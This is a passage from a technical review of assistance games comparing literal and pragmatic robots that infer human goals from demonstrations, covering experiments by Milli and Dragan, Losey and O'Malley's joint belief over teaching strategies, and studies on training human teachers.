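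"Responsive" is a slightly misleading word for the block game. Only the literal robot's move depends on the human's, and it always cancels out what she did. The pragmatic robot puts its block at the side wherever she starts, so her start decides the shape. A machine that always put its block at the side, with no model of her, would give her the same control.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) makes this kind of control the robot's whole objective. The robot acts to increase the human's *empowerment*, the mutual information between her current action and later states of the world, without trying to work out what she wants. This mutual information is roughly how much one could learn about those later states by knowing her current action.

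If the outcome is the finished shape, the human's start carries no information about it when she works with the literal robot, because the shape is always B. With the pragmatic robot and $b = 0.25$, a literal human's start carries 0.95 bits, close to the maximum of 1. But she ends up with the wrong shape in 37.5% of games, compared with 25% with the literal robot. Her start determines the shape without her knowing it, and half the time when she wants B she gets A by accident.

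The paper proves that empowerment gives a lower bound on the reward people earn on average. The proof assumes that the human's possible rewards are spread uniformly, that she and the robot can eventually reach every state, and that the horizon is long enough. It therefore doesn't cover a single move with a lopsided prior.

The two failures still differ in whether the person can correct them. Someone who wants B and keeps getting A from a pragmatic robot can try starting on top, and will then get B every time, while someone who wants A from the literal robot has nothing else to try. The reply is therefore more convincing for a person who will use the same robot repeatedly than for one who uses it once, although a literal robot that updated its prior between games would eventually give the person who wants A what she wants too.

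Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do not prove that pragmatic robots give people more control in every game, and a pragmatic reading can also reduce it. For example, a person might loop back and forth over coloured tiles because she likes standing on them. A literal robot can learn this from her loop, but a pragmatic robot mistakes the loop for a safety lesson, so she would have to convey her taste in tiles some other way.

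### When the robot is wrong about her goal

All the averages so far assume that the robot's prior is right. Suppose a share $q$ of users want A, whatever the robot believes. If the robot's prior for A is below one third and the humans are literal, the literal robot earns $2(1-q)$ and the pragmatic robot earns $1+q$, so the pragmatic robot does better when $q$ exceeds 1/3. For example, if the prior is 0.1 but half the users want A, the literal robot earns 1 and the pragmatic robot earns 1.5.

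The literal robot also earns no more than 1 with pedagogic users, so a literal user with a pragmatic robot, which imagines lessons, now does better than a pedagogic user with a literal robot, which misses them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof requires the robot to best-respond, and a robot with the wrong prior isn't best-responding to any user.

The grass game works the same way. If the robot believes grass is allowed half the time and $c = 0.25$, the pragmatic robot does better with literal humans when grass is actually allowed less than a third of the time.

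The same conflict came up in earlier work on robots that receive orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers the human's preferences from her orders and does what it thinks she would want. The paper proves that if the second robot has the right model and acts on the average of its belief, it does at least as well in expectation as the obedient one. If she makes mistakes, it does better, but only by sometimes disobeying. In simulations, a robot that did not know about some of the features she cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Giving the robot extra, irrelevant features made it more obedient instead.

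Lazarski and Fernández Fisac cite this work as evidence that literal robots are overconfident, a problem they expect pragmatic reasoning to reduce. The work only partly supports them, because a pragmatic robot with the same features missing would be wrong in the same way, and possibly more confident. When the human wanted tomatoes on toast, which the designer had not listed, the pragmatic robot was more confident than the literal one that she wanted soup. The pragmatic robot is also overconfident in the block game when the human is literal. After a side start with $b = 0.25$, it is certain that she wants A, although the correct probability is 0.4.

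Milli and colleagues also found a simpler way to make a robot defer. The robot ignores its prior and acts on the *maximum-likelihood* goal, the one that makes the human's behaviour most probable. They proved that, with a suitable limit on the size of its estimates, such a robot follows her first order whenever any other preference-inferring robot would.

In both games, this rule makes a literal robot act exactly like the pragmatic one. A side start has probability 1 if she wants A and 1/2 if she wants B, so the robot acts as if she wants A. The pavement has probability 1 if grass is forbidden and 1/2 if it is allowed, so the robot stays off the grass. Her control over the robot in these games can therefore come from the robot ignoring its prior, even if it doesn't expect her to teach. The robot also loses the same points as the pragmatic one when the human is literal and the prior was right.

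Milli and Dragan care about how much the human and robot earn on average when the robot may be wrong about how the human behaves. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac want the human to be able to correct the robot when it is wrong about what she wants. The two groups can agree on every number above and still choose different robots. If users are literal and the prior of 0.1 is correct, the pragmatic robot earns an average of 1.1 points instead of 1.8. The one user in ten who wants A can get it, but half of the other nine get A when they wanted B.

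## Tests on human demonstrations, and why a better predictor can infer worse

The theorem that ranks the four human–robot pairs assumes that each robot has the right model of the person it responds to. Milli and Dragan also tested the robots on real people, who may fit neither model, using paths that Ho and colleagues had recorded in the coloured-tile experiment. Sixty people signed up for that experiment. Half crossed the grid only for points, and the other half also wanted to show a partner which colours were safe. Each robot was given only a recorded path and had to infer which of the eight possible reward functions the person had.

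### How the robots guessed

Both robots start by giving each reward function a probability of 1/8 and update this belief by Bayes' rule after every step. The literal robot assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and cares only about points. The pragmatic robot assumes the demonstrator also values, with weight $\kappa$, the probability a literal observer gives to the true reward function. It therefore has to track the imagined observer's belief as well as its own.

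Milli and Dragan took the parameters from the 2018 paper by Ho and colleagues, who had chosen them to make simulated paths look like human ones. For someone doing the task, the temperature, the inverse of $\beta$, is 0.08. At that temperature, an action worth 2 points less than another is about 70 billion times less likely. The teacher has in mind an observer with a temperature of 3, who expects the worse action about half as often as the better one. A single step onto orange does little to convince this observer that orange is safe, so the simulated teacher has a reason to repeat it.

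Milli and Dragan describe the pedagogic model as fitted to human data, but these values were matched by eye. A referee for the NeurIPS conference had made a similar complaint about the first version of the model, calling its comparison with human data "rather qualitative" in the public reviews. The best value of $\alpha$, which sets how selective the teacher is, also varied between lessons. When Ho and colleagues fitted the first version separately to each reward function, the best value was 1 for five of them and 5, 10 and 20 for the other three. A robot that uses one setting for every lesson may misjudge some of them.

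Each robot's guess was the reward function it considered most probable, and its accuracy was the share of paths for which that guess was right. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A robot that was wrong about one colour scored the same as one wrong about all three, so a robot that judged each colour correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would have an accuracy of only 73%.

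### The literal robot did at least as well with teachers

| Rank | Order in the theorem | Order with real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human | Literal robot, people showing |
| 2 | Literal robot, pedagogic human | Pragmatic robot, people showing |
| 3 | Literal robot, literal human | Literal robot, people doing |
| 4 | Pragmatic robot, literal human | Pragmatic robot, people doing |

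The literal robot was significantly more accurate with people who were showing the task than the pragmatic robot was with people who were only doing it, which agrees with the theorem. But the comparison that matters to a designer is between the two robots working with the same people. Surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot, which expects teaching, was slightly less accurate than the literal one.

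That last difference was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that a literal robot is better with teachers. But the pragmatic robot, which was designed to learn from teachers, did not clearly do better with them either.

Milli and Dragan then replaced the people with simulated humans who followed the two models exactly. With a simulated teacher, the pragmatic robot was more accurate than the literal one, as the theorem requires, so its trouble with real teachers must come from how those teachers differ from the model.

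### Were the teachers only half teaching?

Milli and Dragan first guessed that people in the "show" condition sometimes behaved literally. In the theorem, the literal robot's two payoffs lie between the pragmatic robot's best and worst. A partly literal human should therefore lower the pragmatic robot's payoff more than the literal robot's.

To test this, Milli and Dragan checked which model described each person better. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0% of those demonstrating it. In a group of about 30, that means nine people who were supposed to teach took paths that looked more like ordinary task behaviour. When they simulated a population in which only 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

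These figures also imply that the pragmatic robot often misread the simulated literal humans. Its accuracy in the mixed population is a weighted average, so if it was right almost every time with the 70% who taught, it must have been right only about two times in three with the others.

A second analysis let each person switch between the two kinds of behaviour from step to step:

$$H_M(a \mid s; \theta) = w\, H_P(a \mid s; \theta) + (1 - w)\, H_L(a \mid s; \theta).$$

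Here $H_L$ and $H_P$ are the literal and pedagogic models, and $w$ is the probability that the person follows the pedagogic one on a given step. Across everyone in the "show" condition, the best value of $w$ was 0.5. The pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time with simulated humans who had this value. But the best values for individuals differed widely and tended to cluster into two groups. When each simulated human had the $w$ of a real person, accuracy fell to 90% again, so using a single value for everyone had overstated how well the robot would do with a varied group.

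Milli and Dragan count the mixture's better fit as evidence that teachers are partly literal. This is less convincing because even mixtures with $w = 0.01$ or $w = 0.99$ fitted far better than either pure model, and a person who follows one model 99% of the time is hardly "in between" the two.

A likelihood score would produce this pattern whenever each model assigns almost no probability to some human actions. Suppose the literal model gives an action a probability of one in a million and the pedagogic model gives it one half. Mixing in 1% of the pedagogic model raises the action's probability to about 0.005, which adds 8.5 to the log-likelihood. On any other step, the mixing subtracts at most 0.01. The mixture therefore scores higher than the literal model if such an action occurs more than about once in 850 steps. The higher score could mean that people switch between doing and teaching,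 or only that both models are occasionally very wrong.

Partial teaching doesn't fully explain the result. At 90%, the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one in the simulations, but with real teachers it did slightly worse. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in other, unidentified ways, and that the literal robot performs better when they do. They consider this a stronger reason to prefer the literal robot than its tolerance of mixtures.

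They do not say what the other departures are. One candidate is the length of the lessons, since some people took more than 25 steps. If an error in the robot's model made each step favour a wrong reward function by a factor of 1.3, 25 steps would favour it by a factor of about 700. Errors can build up like this in either robot, but the pragmatic robot has more possible sources of error, because its predictions also depend on $\kappa$, how far ahead the teacher plans, and what she thinks the observer believes.

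### When a better predictor infers worse

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot by giving it a more accurate model of people, the mixture. The mixture predicted the teachers' steps much better than the pedagogic model alone, but the robot's guesses about the teachers' reward functions got no better.

In their explanation, predicting what someone will do and inferring what she wants are different tasks, and a model can improve at the first while getting worse at the second. They prove that this is possible with a small example. It is easier to follow in the kitchen, with two goals and three ingredients. The data consist of nine observations:

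| Goal | Bread | Meat | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Soup | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Two models give the probability of each ingredient under each goal. They differ only in the last row:

| Goal | Model 1: bread, meat, tomatoes | Model 2: bread, meat, tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Soup | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |

The *predictive likelihood* of a model is the product of the probabilities it gives to the observed ingredients, given the goals. For the first model this is

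$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^6 \left(\tfrac13\right)^3 \approx 0.0033,$$

and for the second it is

$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^4 \left(\tfrac13\right)^5 \approx 0.0008.$$

The first model predicts four times as well. No model could do better on these data, because the first model's probabilities equal the observed frequencies.

The *inferential likelihood* is instead the product of the probabilities that the robot gives to the true goals after seeing the ingredients. Milli and Dragan assume that the robot initially considers both goals equally likely. Whichever model the robot uses, bread proves that the goal is a sandwich and tomatoes prove that it is soup, so the models differ only on the three observations of meat.

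With the first model, meat leaves the robot undecided, so the inferential likelihood is $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$. With the second, meat raises the belief in soup to 2/3. Meat came from a soup-maker twice and from a sandwich-maker once, which gives

$$\tfrac13 \times \left(\tfrac23\right)^2 \approx 0.148.$$

The worse predictor is therefore better at inferring goals. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3. That would give 0.099 and contradict the claim, but the correct exponent is 2, and the claim holds.)

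However, the example depends on the robot starting with equal probabilities for the two goals when six of the nine observations come from soup-makers. The second model overstates how often soup-makers choose meat, which happens to compensate for the robot's low starting probability for soup. If the robot started with the correct probability of 2/3 for soup, the first model would score 0.148 and the second 0.128, so the better predictor would also infer better. In the tile experiment, everyone faced each of the eight reward functions once, so the robots' equal starting probabilities were correct and this kind of compensation cannot explain their results.

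The general point survives without the mismatch. By Bayes' rule, for any model $m$,

$$m(x \mid \theta)\, P(\theta) = m(\theta \mid x)\, m(x).$$

A model predicts well if it links actions to the right goals, which is the factor $m(\theta \mid x)$, or if it accurately estimates how common each action is overall, which is the factor $m(x)$. Only the first factor helps the robot infer a goal.

Suppose soup and sandwiches are equally common, and that half the time the human just waits, whichever dish she wants. Otherwise she picks the ingredient that suits her dish, tomatoes for soup and bread for a sandwich, four times in five. One model includes the correct rate of waiting but makes bread and tomatoes equally likely under both goals. Another includes the correct four-to-one preference but a waiting rate of only 2%. The first model predicts her actions better, giving them a geometric mean probability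 of 0.35, compared with 0.11 for the second. Yet a robot using the first model can only guess which dish she wants, and is right half the time, while a robot using the second is right 65% of the time.

Something similar could happen with the tiles. A model of teaching can predict people's paths much better by giving loops a higher probability, even if it is wrong about which loops go with which lesson. The pedagogic model did predict the teachers' paths better overall than the literal model, but the robot that used it did no better than the robot that used the literal model. Milli and Dragan suggest this may be because better prediction does not guarantee better inference, but they do not show where the robot's inferences went wrong.

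They also mention a possible remedy, which is to choose the model that maximises inferential likelihood directly. This is harder to calculate because the probability of the true goal depends on how well every other goal would explain the same action.

### What the recorded paths leave out

All the paths came from one grid and one family of models, so the result is evidence against this pragmatic robot more than against pragmatic robots in general. A robot with a better account of how people teach might have benefited from using it. Ho and colleagues' human observers who expected a lesson were slightly more accurate, which hints at this.

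Scoring only the most probable reward function also hides differences that would matter if the robot had to act. A robot that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and one that gives it 0.99 both count as correct, provided no other answer ranks higher. Wrong answers also count equally, although acting on some would lose more points than acting on others. The less accurate robot could in principle earn more points, which the experiment does not measure.

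The people who made the paths were also teaching another person. They could expect a human partner to notice a deliberate loop and wonder about its purpose, but the pedagogic model assumes that they were teaching a literal observer. They never saw what the learner had understood, whereas in an assistance game, someone who sees the robot head for the wrong tile can change her lesson.

### A pilot study in the kitchen

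Malik and colleagues tested people in that more interactive setting, in a study they call "very preliminary". Twelve people cooked with two virtual robots, one trained for the pragmatic-pedagogic solution and the other with IRL. Each game had three ingredients and two turns, and the human saw the robot's move before making her own. Each person played four games with each robot, with the number of possible recipes rising from two to five. The order of the robots varied between people.

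The experimenters introduced the pragmatic robot as a "student" that expected to be taught, and the other as an "observer" that would learn by watching people do the task as well as they could.

Across all games, the pairs with the pragmatic robot made the right dish somewhat more often, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.08$). The robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the pragmatic robot did significantly better with five. The five-recipe comparison is based on only 12 games with each robot.

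The lack of a difference in the easier games fits Malik and colleagues' simulations, in which a literal robot could do as well as a pragmatic one when the human taught. If the participants taught both robots, the IRL robot could have benefited too. Many said they behaved similarly with both, and one described "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible".

This makes the pilot more useful to a designer than one would expect from its instructions. To the extent that people taught the observer as well as the student, the study compares two robots with the same kind of human. If people had taught the student and ignored the observer, both the human and the robot would have differed between the conditions.

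People's opinions of the robots differed more clearly than the scores did. Ten of the 12 people preferred the pragmatic robot, and nine found it easier to work with. They also rated it higher for fluency, contribution, trustworthiness, capability and predictability. The labels may have influenced these ratings, since people knew that one robot was supposed to understand their lessons.

Malik and colleagues point out that such a short task may make teaching unusually easy. Ten of the participants were men, and ten had a technical background, which may have helped them understand the robots better than most users would. As in the simulations, some of the pragmatic robot's advantage could come from a better division of the work.

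Milli and Dragan found no significant difference between the robots when people taught, and the pilot showed a benefit only in its hardest game. These results are compatible, but neither study is large enough to settle how much a robot gains by expecting real people to teach.

### Few later tests with users

Later studies have seldom tested both a pragmatic and a literal robot with real users. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues tested their pragmatic learners with artificial teachers. Yuan (2022) developed a theory of learning as communication and tried it on a human–robot interaction task, but mainly to show that the method was practical and could scale.

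Another user study, in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), varied how a robot asked for a demonstration. People physically guided the robot as it moved a mug, and the experimenters asked them to concentrate on what the robot didn't understand, which in the main tasks concerned a person or a laptop. The robot either just asked for a demonstration, first showed how it thought it should move, or explained what it didn't understand. A test of pragmatic robots would instead have to compare ways of interpreting a demonstration.

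Milli and Dragan suggested helping people become better teachers. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) provides evidence that this can work. Its method measures how well a robot performs after learning from successful demonstrations, then uses the results to guide the human through augmented reality. In simulation, every demonstration completed the task, but variation in path, timing or angle of contact lowered the robot's later success rate by an average of 70 percentage points.

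In a study with 20 novices, robots that learned from trained people succeeded more often than robots that learned from untrained people, by 63 points in moving blocks and 55 points in a longer task. The benefit remained after the guidance stopped. Two months later, without further practice, the trained group still had an advantage of 24 points when teaching a robot to avoid obstacles and 39 points with unfamiliar fruit.

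These robots learned how to act from the demonstrations, so their teachers needed to avoid variation that made the movements harder to learn. Someone teaching a robot which tiles are safe may instead need to vary their path and cross tiles of several colours. Training can make people better teachers, but what they should be trained to do depends on how the robot learns.

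## Robots that estimate how their user teaches

A designer who doesn't know whether users will teach can have the robot estimate this. The robot then keeps a belief about the person's goal and another about her *teaching strategy*, the rule that links what she wants to what she does. It learns about both from the same actions.

### One belief about two unknowns

Let $\phi$ be the human's strategy. The robot gives a probability $b(\theta, \phi)$ to every combination of goal and strategy and revises it by Bayes' rule:

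$$b'(\theta, \phi) \propto \pi^H(a \mid s; \theta, \phi)\, b(\theta, \phi).$$

Literal and pragmatic robots are special cases of a robot that estimates how its user teaches. A literal robot is certain that its user is literal, and a pragmatic robot is certain that its user is pedagogic.

In the grass example, a literal human crosses allowed grass half the time, a pedagogic human always does, and neither crosses forbidden grass. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on the grass and thinks she is pedagogic with probability $q$. When she takes the pavement, its belief that grass is allowed becomes

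$$\frac{\frac12 (1-q) \cdot \frac12}{\frac12 (1-q) \cdot \frac12 + \frac12} = \frac{1-q}{3-q}.$$

This is 1/3 at $q = 0$, as for the literal robot, and 0 at $q = 1$, as for the pragmatic one. At $q = 0.5$ it is 0.2, and the full belief changes like this:

| Combination | Before | After pavement | After grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed, literal | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Allowed, pedagogic | 0.25 | 0 | 0.67 |
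| Forbidden, literal | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Forbidden, pedagogic | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |

This hedging doesn't help the robot after a single walk. If half of all users teach and crossing forbidden grass loses 0.25, the hedging robot averages 0.375, the same as the literal and pragmatic robots. A robot that always knew which kind of person it was with would average 0.4375. The hedging robot has to see the same person more than once to close any of that gap.

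Suppose she then passes a second lawn, which has its own rule, and takes the pavement. Crossing this lawn is worthwhile for the robot only if it believes crossing is allowed with probability above 0.2. If she crossed the first lawn, the robot now assigns probability 2/3 to her being pedagogic, and its belief that crossing the second is allowed falls to 0.14, so it stays off. If she took the pavement at the first lawn too, the robot assigns a probability of only 0.4 to her being pedagogic, and its belief falls to 0.23, so it crosses.

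### Short screws and small grids

In *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, Losey and O'Malley (2019) proposed this joint belief for robots that are unsure how a user teaches. In their first example, a person points to one short screw, and the robot sorts ten screws into short and long. Some people tend to point to a short screw near the cut-off, which is the most helpful choice. Others point to any short screw at random.

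In a noiseless version, ten screws have lengths from 1 to 10, ten cut-offs are equally likely, and half of all people always point to the longest screw that counts as short. If someone points to length 5, the robot assigns a probability of 0.65 that the cut-off is 5 and 0.54 that she chose helpfully. If she points to 5 again on the next round, these probabilities rise to 0.92 and 0.89. If she points to 3 instead, she cannot have been choosing helpfully, and the probability that the cut-off is 5 drops to 0.32.

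Losey and O'Malley simulated 100,000 users and compared the joint robot with two robots that each assumed one strategy and a third that averaged over both strategies without updating how likely each one was. The joint robot made the fewest errors over repeated rounds. After one round it was level with the averaging robot, because it had not yet been able to use what it had learned about the user. When 90% of users chose helpfully but the joint robot's initial estimate was 50%, its performance still approached that of an ideal robot that was given each user's strategy. In this case, the averaging robot did worse than the robot that assumed every user was helpful.

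Their larger test used grids of 64 squares, with 4, 8 or 16 features that could affect the reward. The simulated human chose an action for every square by the rule

$$\pi^H(a \mid s; \theta, \phi) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\big[Q(s,a;\theta) + \phi\,\big(R(s';\theta) - R(s;\theta)\big)\big]\Big),$$

where $s'$ is the next square. At $\phi = 0$ she is an ordinary Boltzmann-rational human. Towards $\phi = 1$ she favours squares with a high immediate reward, and towards $\phi = -1$ squares with a low one. Each of the nine combinations of feature count and $\beta$ had 100 users, with strategies spread evenly from $-1$ to 1. The joint robot lost significantly less reward than robots that assumed $\phi = 1$ or $\phi = -1$ in all nine. It also estimated the reward more accurately, except with 16 features and the noisiest users, where it did no better than the robot that assumed $\phi = 1$ ($p = 0.498$).

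The fixed robots in this test were easy to beat because each assumed an extreme value of $\phi$. The test didn't include a robot that assumed $\phi = 0$, the middle of the range and the usual choice in IRL, so it doesn't show how much a joint belief would add to ordinary IRL. None of the simulated humans chose actions based on what the robot would infer, so they were not pedagogic in the sense of an assistance game.

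The joint robot could learn the right reward without correctly identifying the user's strategy. With the most rational users, it had trouble telling apart different positive values of $\phi$, because those values led to similar demonstrations. When Losey and O'Malley made some of the human's actions completely random, the robot's estimate of her strategy got worse as the randomness increased, but it still lost about as little reward as a robot that knew the strategy.

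### People who fit none of the strategies

These results seem to conflict with those of Milli and Dragan, whose pragmatic robot did no better on human demonstrations when it used a better-fitting mixture of the literal and pedagogic models. Unlike the robot in these results, theirs was an averaging robot, because the mixture gave every step the same fixed chance of being pedagogic. A joint robot would have used the early part of each path to judge whether that person was teaching, which might have helped because people in the experiment differed widely.

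Estimating the user's strategy would have helped only if the literal and pedagogic models described people accurately, and Milli and Dragan concluded that people also depart from both in unidentified ways. A robot with a belief over strategies can learn which of the listed strategies a person follows, but it can't add a new one to the list.

Suppose a user always takes the pavement to keep her shoes dry, and the robot considers only literal and pedagogic humans, each with probability 0.5. After she passes the same lawn five times, the robot's belief that grass is allowed is below 0.02 and still falling. Random errors tend to cancel out over time, but a habit pushes the belief in the same direction on every walk, so the test with random actions provides little evidence about robustness to habits.

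If the designer adds "always takes the pavement" to the list with probability 0.1, the belief never falls below 0.09. The robot avoids false certainty, but it still can't learn from her walks whether grass is allowed, because she would take the pavement either way.

Losey and O'Malley acknowledge that a wrong list is often unavoidable, and suggest extending it with data from earlier trials. Such data can reveal habits like the one Ham and colleagues found in teachers, who tended to order bead patterns from the left. A model that included both this habit and teaching fitted better than one with the habit alone, so people were doing both.

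The robot also needs to know how common each strategy is, which varies with the task. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) paired a learner, who collected coloured shapes without knowing their values, with a teacher who could see the values. In one version, the teacher replayed each round while the learner watched. The teacher's own score didn't count, so she could have picked up a single object to show its value, or a bad one as a warning. Most teachers played for the highest score, and the other rounds showed no clear strategy. Their learners still averaged about 100 points, compared with 59 for people without a teacher. In this task, a robot that assumed its user was literal would have been mostly right, even though the users had been asked to teach.

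### Two explanations for one action

Even with a complete list, the same action may fit different goals under different strategies. The person who loops over coloured tiles, for instance, may be a literal human who likes standing on them or a pedagogic human showing that they are harmless. As before, the robot initially gives a probability of 0.05 to her liking the tiles, a literal human who finds them merely harmless makes the loop 1% of the time, and everyone else makes it half the time.

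The robot's belief that she likes the tiles rises only to 0.09 if it thinks half of all people teach, but to 0.57 if it thinks 2% do. The loop is the same in both cases, so the robot's conclusion depends mostly on what it assumed beforehand.

A second loop helps the robot if the lesson is over by then. Once the robot has shown her that it knows the colours are safe, a teacher has no further reason to loop, so she does it only 1% of the time unless she likes the tiles. For the robot that started with $q = 0.5$, the probability that she likes the tiles rises from 0.09 to 0.84 if she loops again and falls to 0.05 if she goes straight to the goal.

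A robot can't always learn how its user teaches from more observations of the same kind. Suppose it watches someone pass hundreds of different lawns and doesn't know how many of them are allowed. If she crosses 40% of them, she may be a pedagogic human in a town where 40% of lawns are allowed, or a literal human in a town where 80% are. Both would produce the same walks. But none of the lawns she avoids are allowed in the first town, while two thirds of them are in the second.

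To tell these explanations apart, the robot needs to learn the rule for some lawns from another source, such as a sign she didn't know it would read. If a lawn she avoided turns out to be allowed, she is not the pedagogic human. Each avoided lawn that turns out to be forbidden triples the odds that she is the pedagogic human.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* deals with a similar ambiguity in demonstrations of how to carry a mug. If the mug's distance from a laptop varies widely, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the mug upright. In the paper's model, the probability of a movement depends on the importance of each feature multiplied by the attention the person paid to it. If the product is zero, more demonstrations of the same kind can't show which of the two was zero. So the robot looks for features that vary a lot, names one it is unsure about, and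 asks for demonstrations with that feature in mind. If it asks about the laptop and the distance still varies, the person probably doesn't care about the laptop.

In the paper's study with 12 people, new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the feature. The reward got slightly worse when the robot only asked for more demonstrations (−0.018) or first showed how it would move (−0.016). But the experimenters had told everyone that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one. The study shows that people can direct their attention when asked, but it didn't test whether the robot could recognise real indifference.

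### Showing the teacher what the robot has learned

Milli and Dragan prefer instead to keep the robot simple and make it easier to teach. Human learners already help their teachers in this way. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (Chen, Palacci and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 312 adults. Teachers adjusted their examples to what learners knew and to the feedback learners gave, and learners gave more feedback when an example didn't fit their background knowledge.

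Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, gave a literal robot something similar. The teacher sorts objects into three bins, putting objects near the bins into the closest one and objects further out into the bin of the same shape. Whenever she picks up an object, the robot indicates where it expects her to put it, so a wrong guess shows her what it still has to learn.

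Online, 87 people taught a virtual version of the robot, first without this feedback and then with it. The effect depended on what was wrong with the learner:

| Learner | Effect of feedback on learning | Effect on the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| No initial preference | No difference | Judged the learner's knowledge more accurately |
| Strongly expects the closest bin | Better | Showed more of the outer objects |
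| Cannot represent shape | Worse | Gave more examples, and judged the learner more accurately |

The last learner could never have learned the shape rule, however well people taught. Feedback let teachers discover this, but only after they had given extra examples trying to teach it. Similarly, a robot in an assistance game cannot learn its user's goal if that goal is missing from the set it considers.

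In a second study, 17 people taught a real robot that expected the closest bin and looked towards its guess. Nine understood what the gaze meant, and the robot learned better only from those nine. The other eight thought it was watching the object or nodding. Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice could explain some of the improvement, but then those eight should have improved too.

Showing a prediction helped here, but showing a whole movement did not help people teach the mug task. One likely reason is that a wrong bin directly reveals a wrong rule, while someone watching an arm move past a laptop has to work out which of four features went wrong.

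Designers can also train the teacher beforehand. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, gave novices guidance based on machine teaching. With eight demonstrations, the guidance improved robot learning by 89% on the skill people had practised teaching and by 70% on skills they had not.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) goes further and studies ways to make people behave as the learning algorithm assumes. The algorithm learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. The paper tests showing people the quantities used in the algorithm's model of their choices, training them to follow that model, and rewording the question. The first method is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the reward that the system is supposed to learn. Rewording is the easiest to use, but it had significant effects only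 for some models in some settings.

### When the strategy changes

Feedback from a robot about what it has learned works because it changes how people teach. This creates a difficulty for robots that estimate a person's teaching strategy. Losey and O'Malley assume that each person's strategy is constant and that the robot's behaviour doesn't affect it.

People adapt their teaching even when a robot only appears to learn. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, the robot's knowledge never changed, but scripted behaviour, gaze or responsiveness made it seem to learn. Its teachers still altered their demonstrations, exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing. What a robot shows therefore has to match what it has inferred, or people will put effort into lessons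 that have no effect.

Losey and O'Malley suggest letting the robot gradually forget old evidence about the user's strategy, or modelling how strategies change. Suppose a robot has become certain that someone is literal, because she avoided a lawn that turned out to be allowed. She then sees it make a mistake and starts to teach. If the robot assumes that strategies are constant, it will treat her as literal forever. If it allows a 10% chance of a change before each new lawn, its belief that she is teaching rises to 0.59 after three crossings in a row. But it can then never be quite sure about someone whose strategy stays the same.
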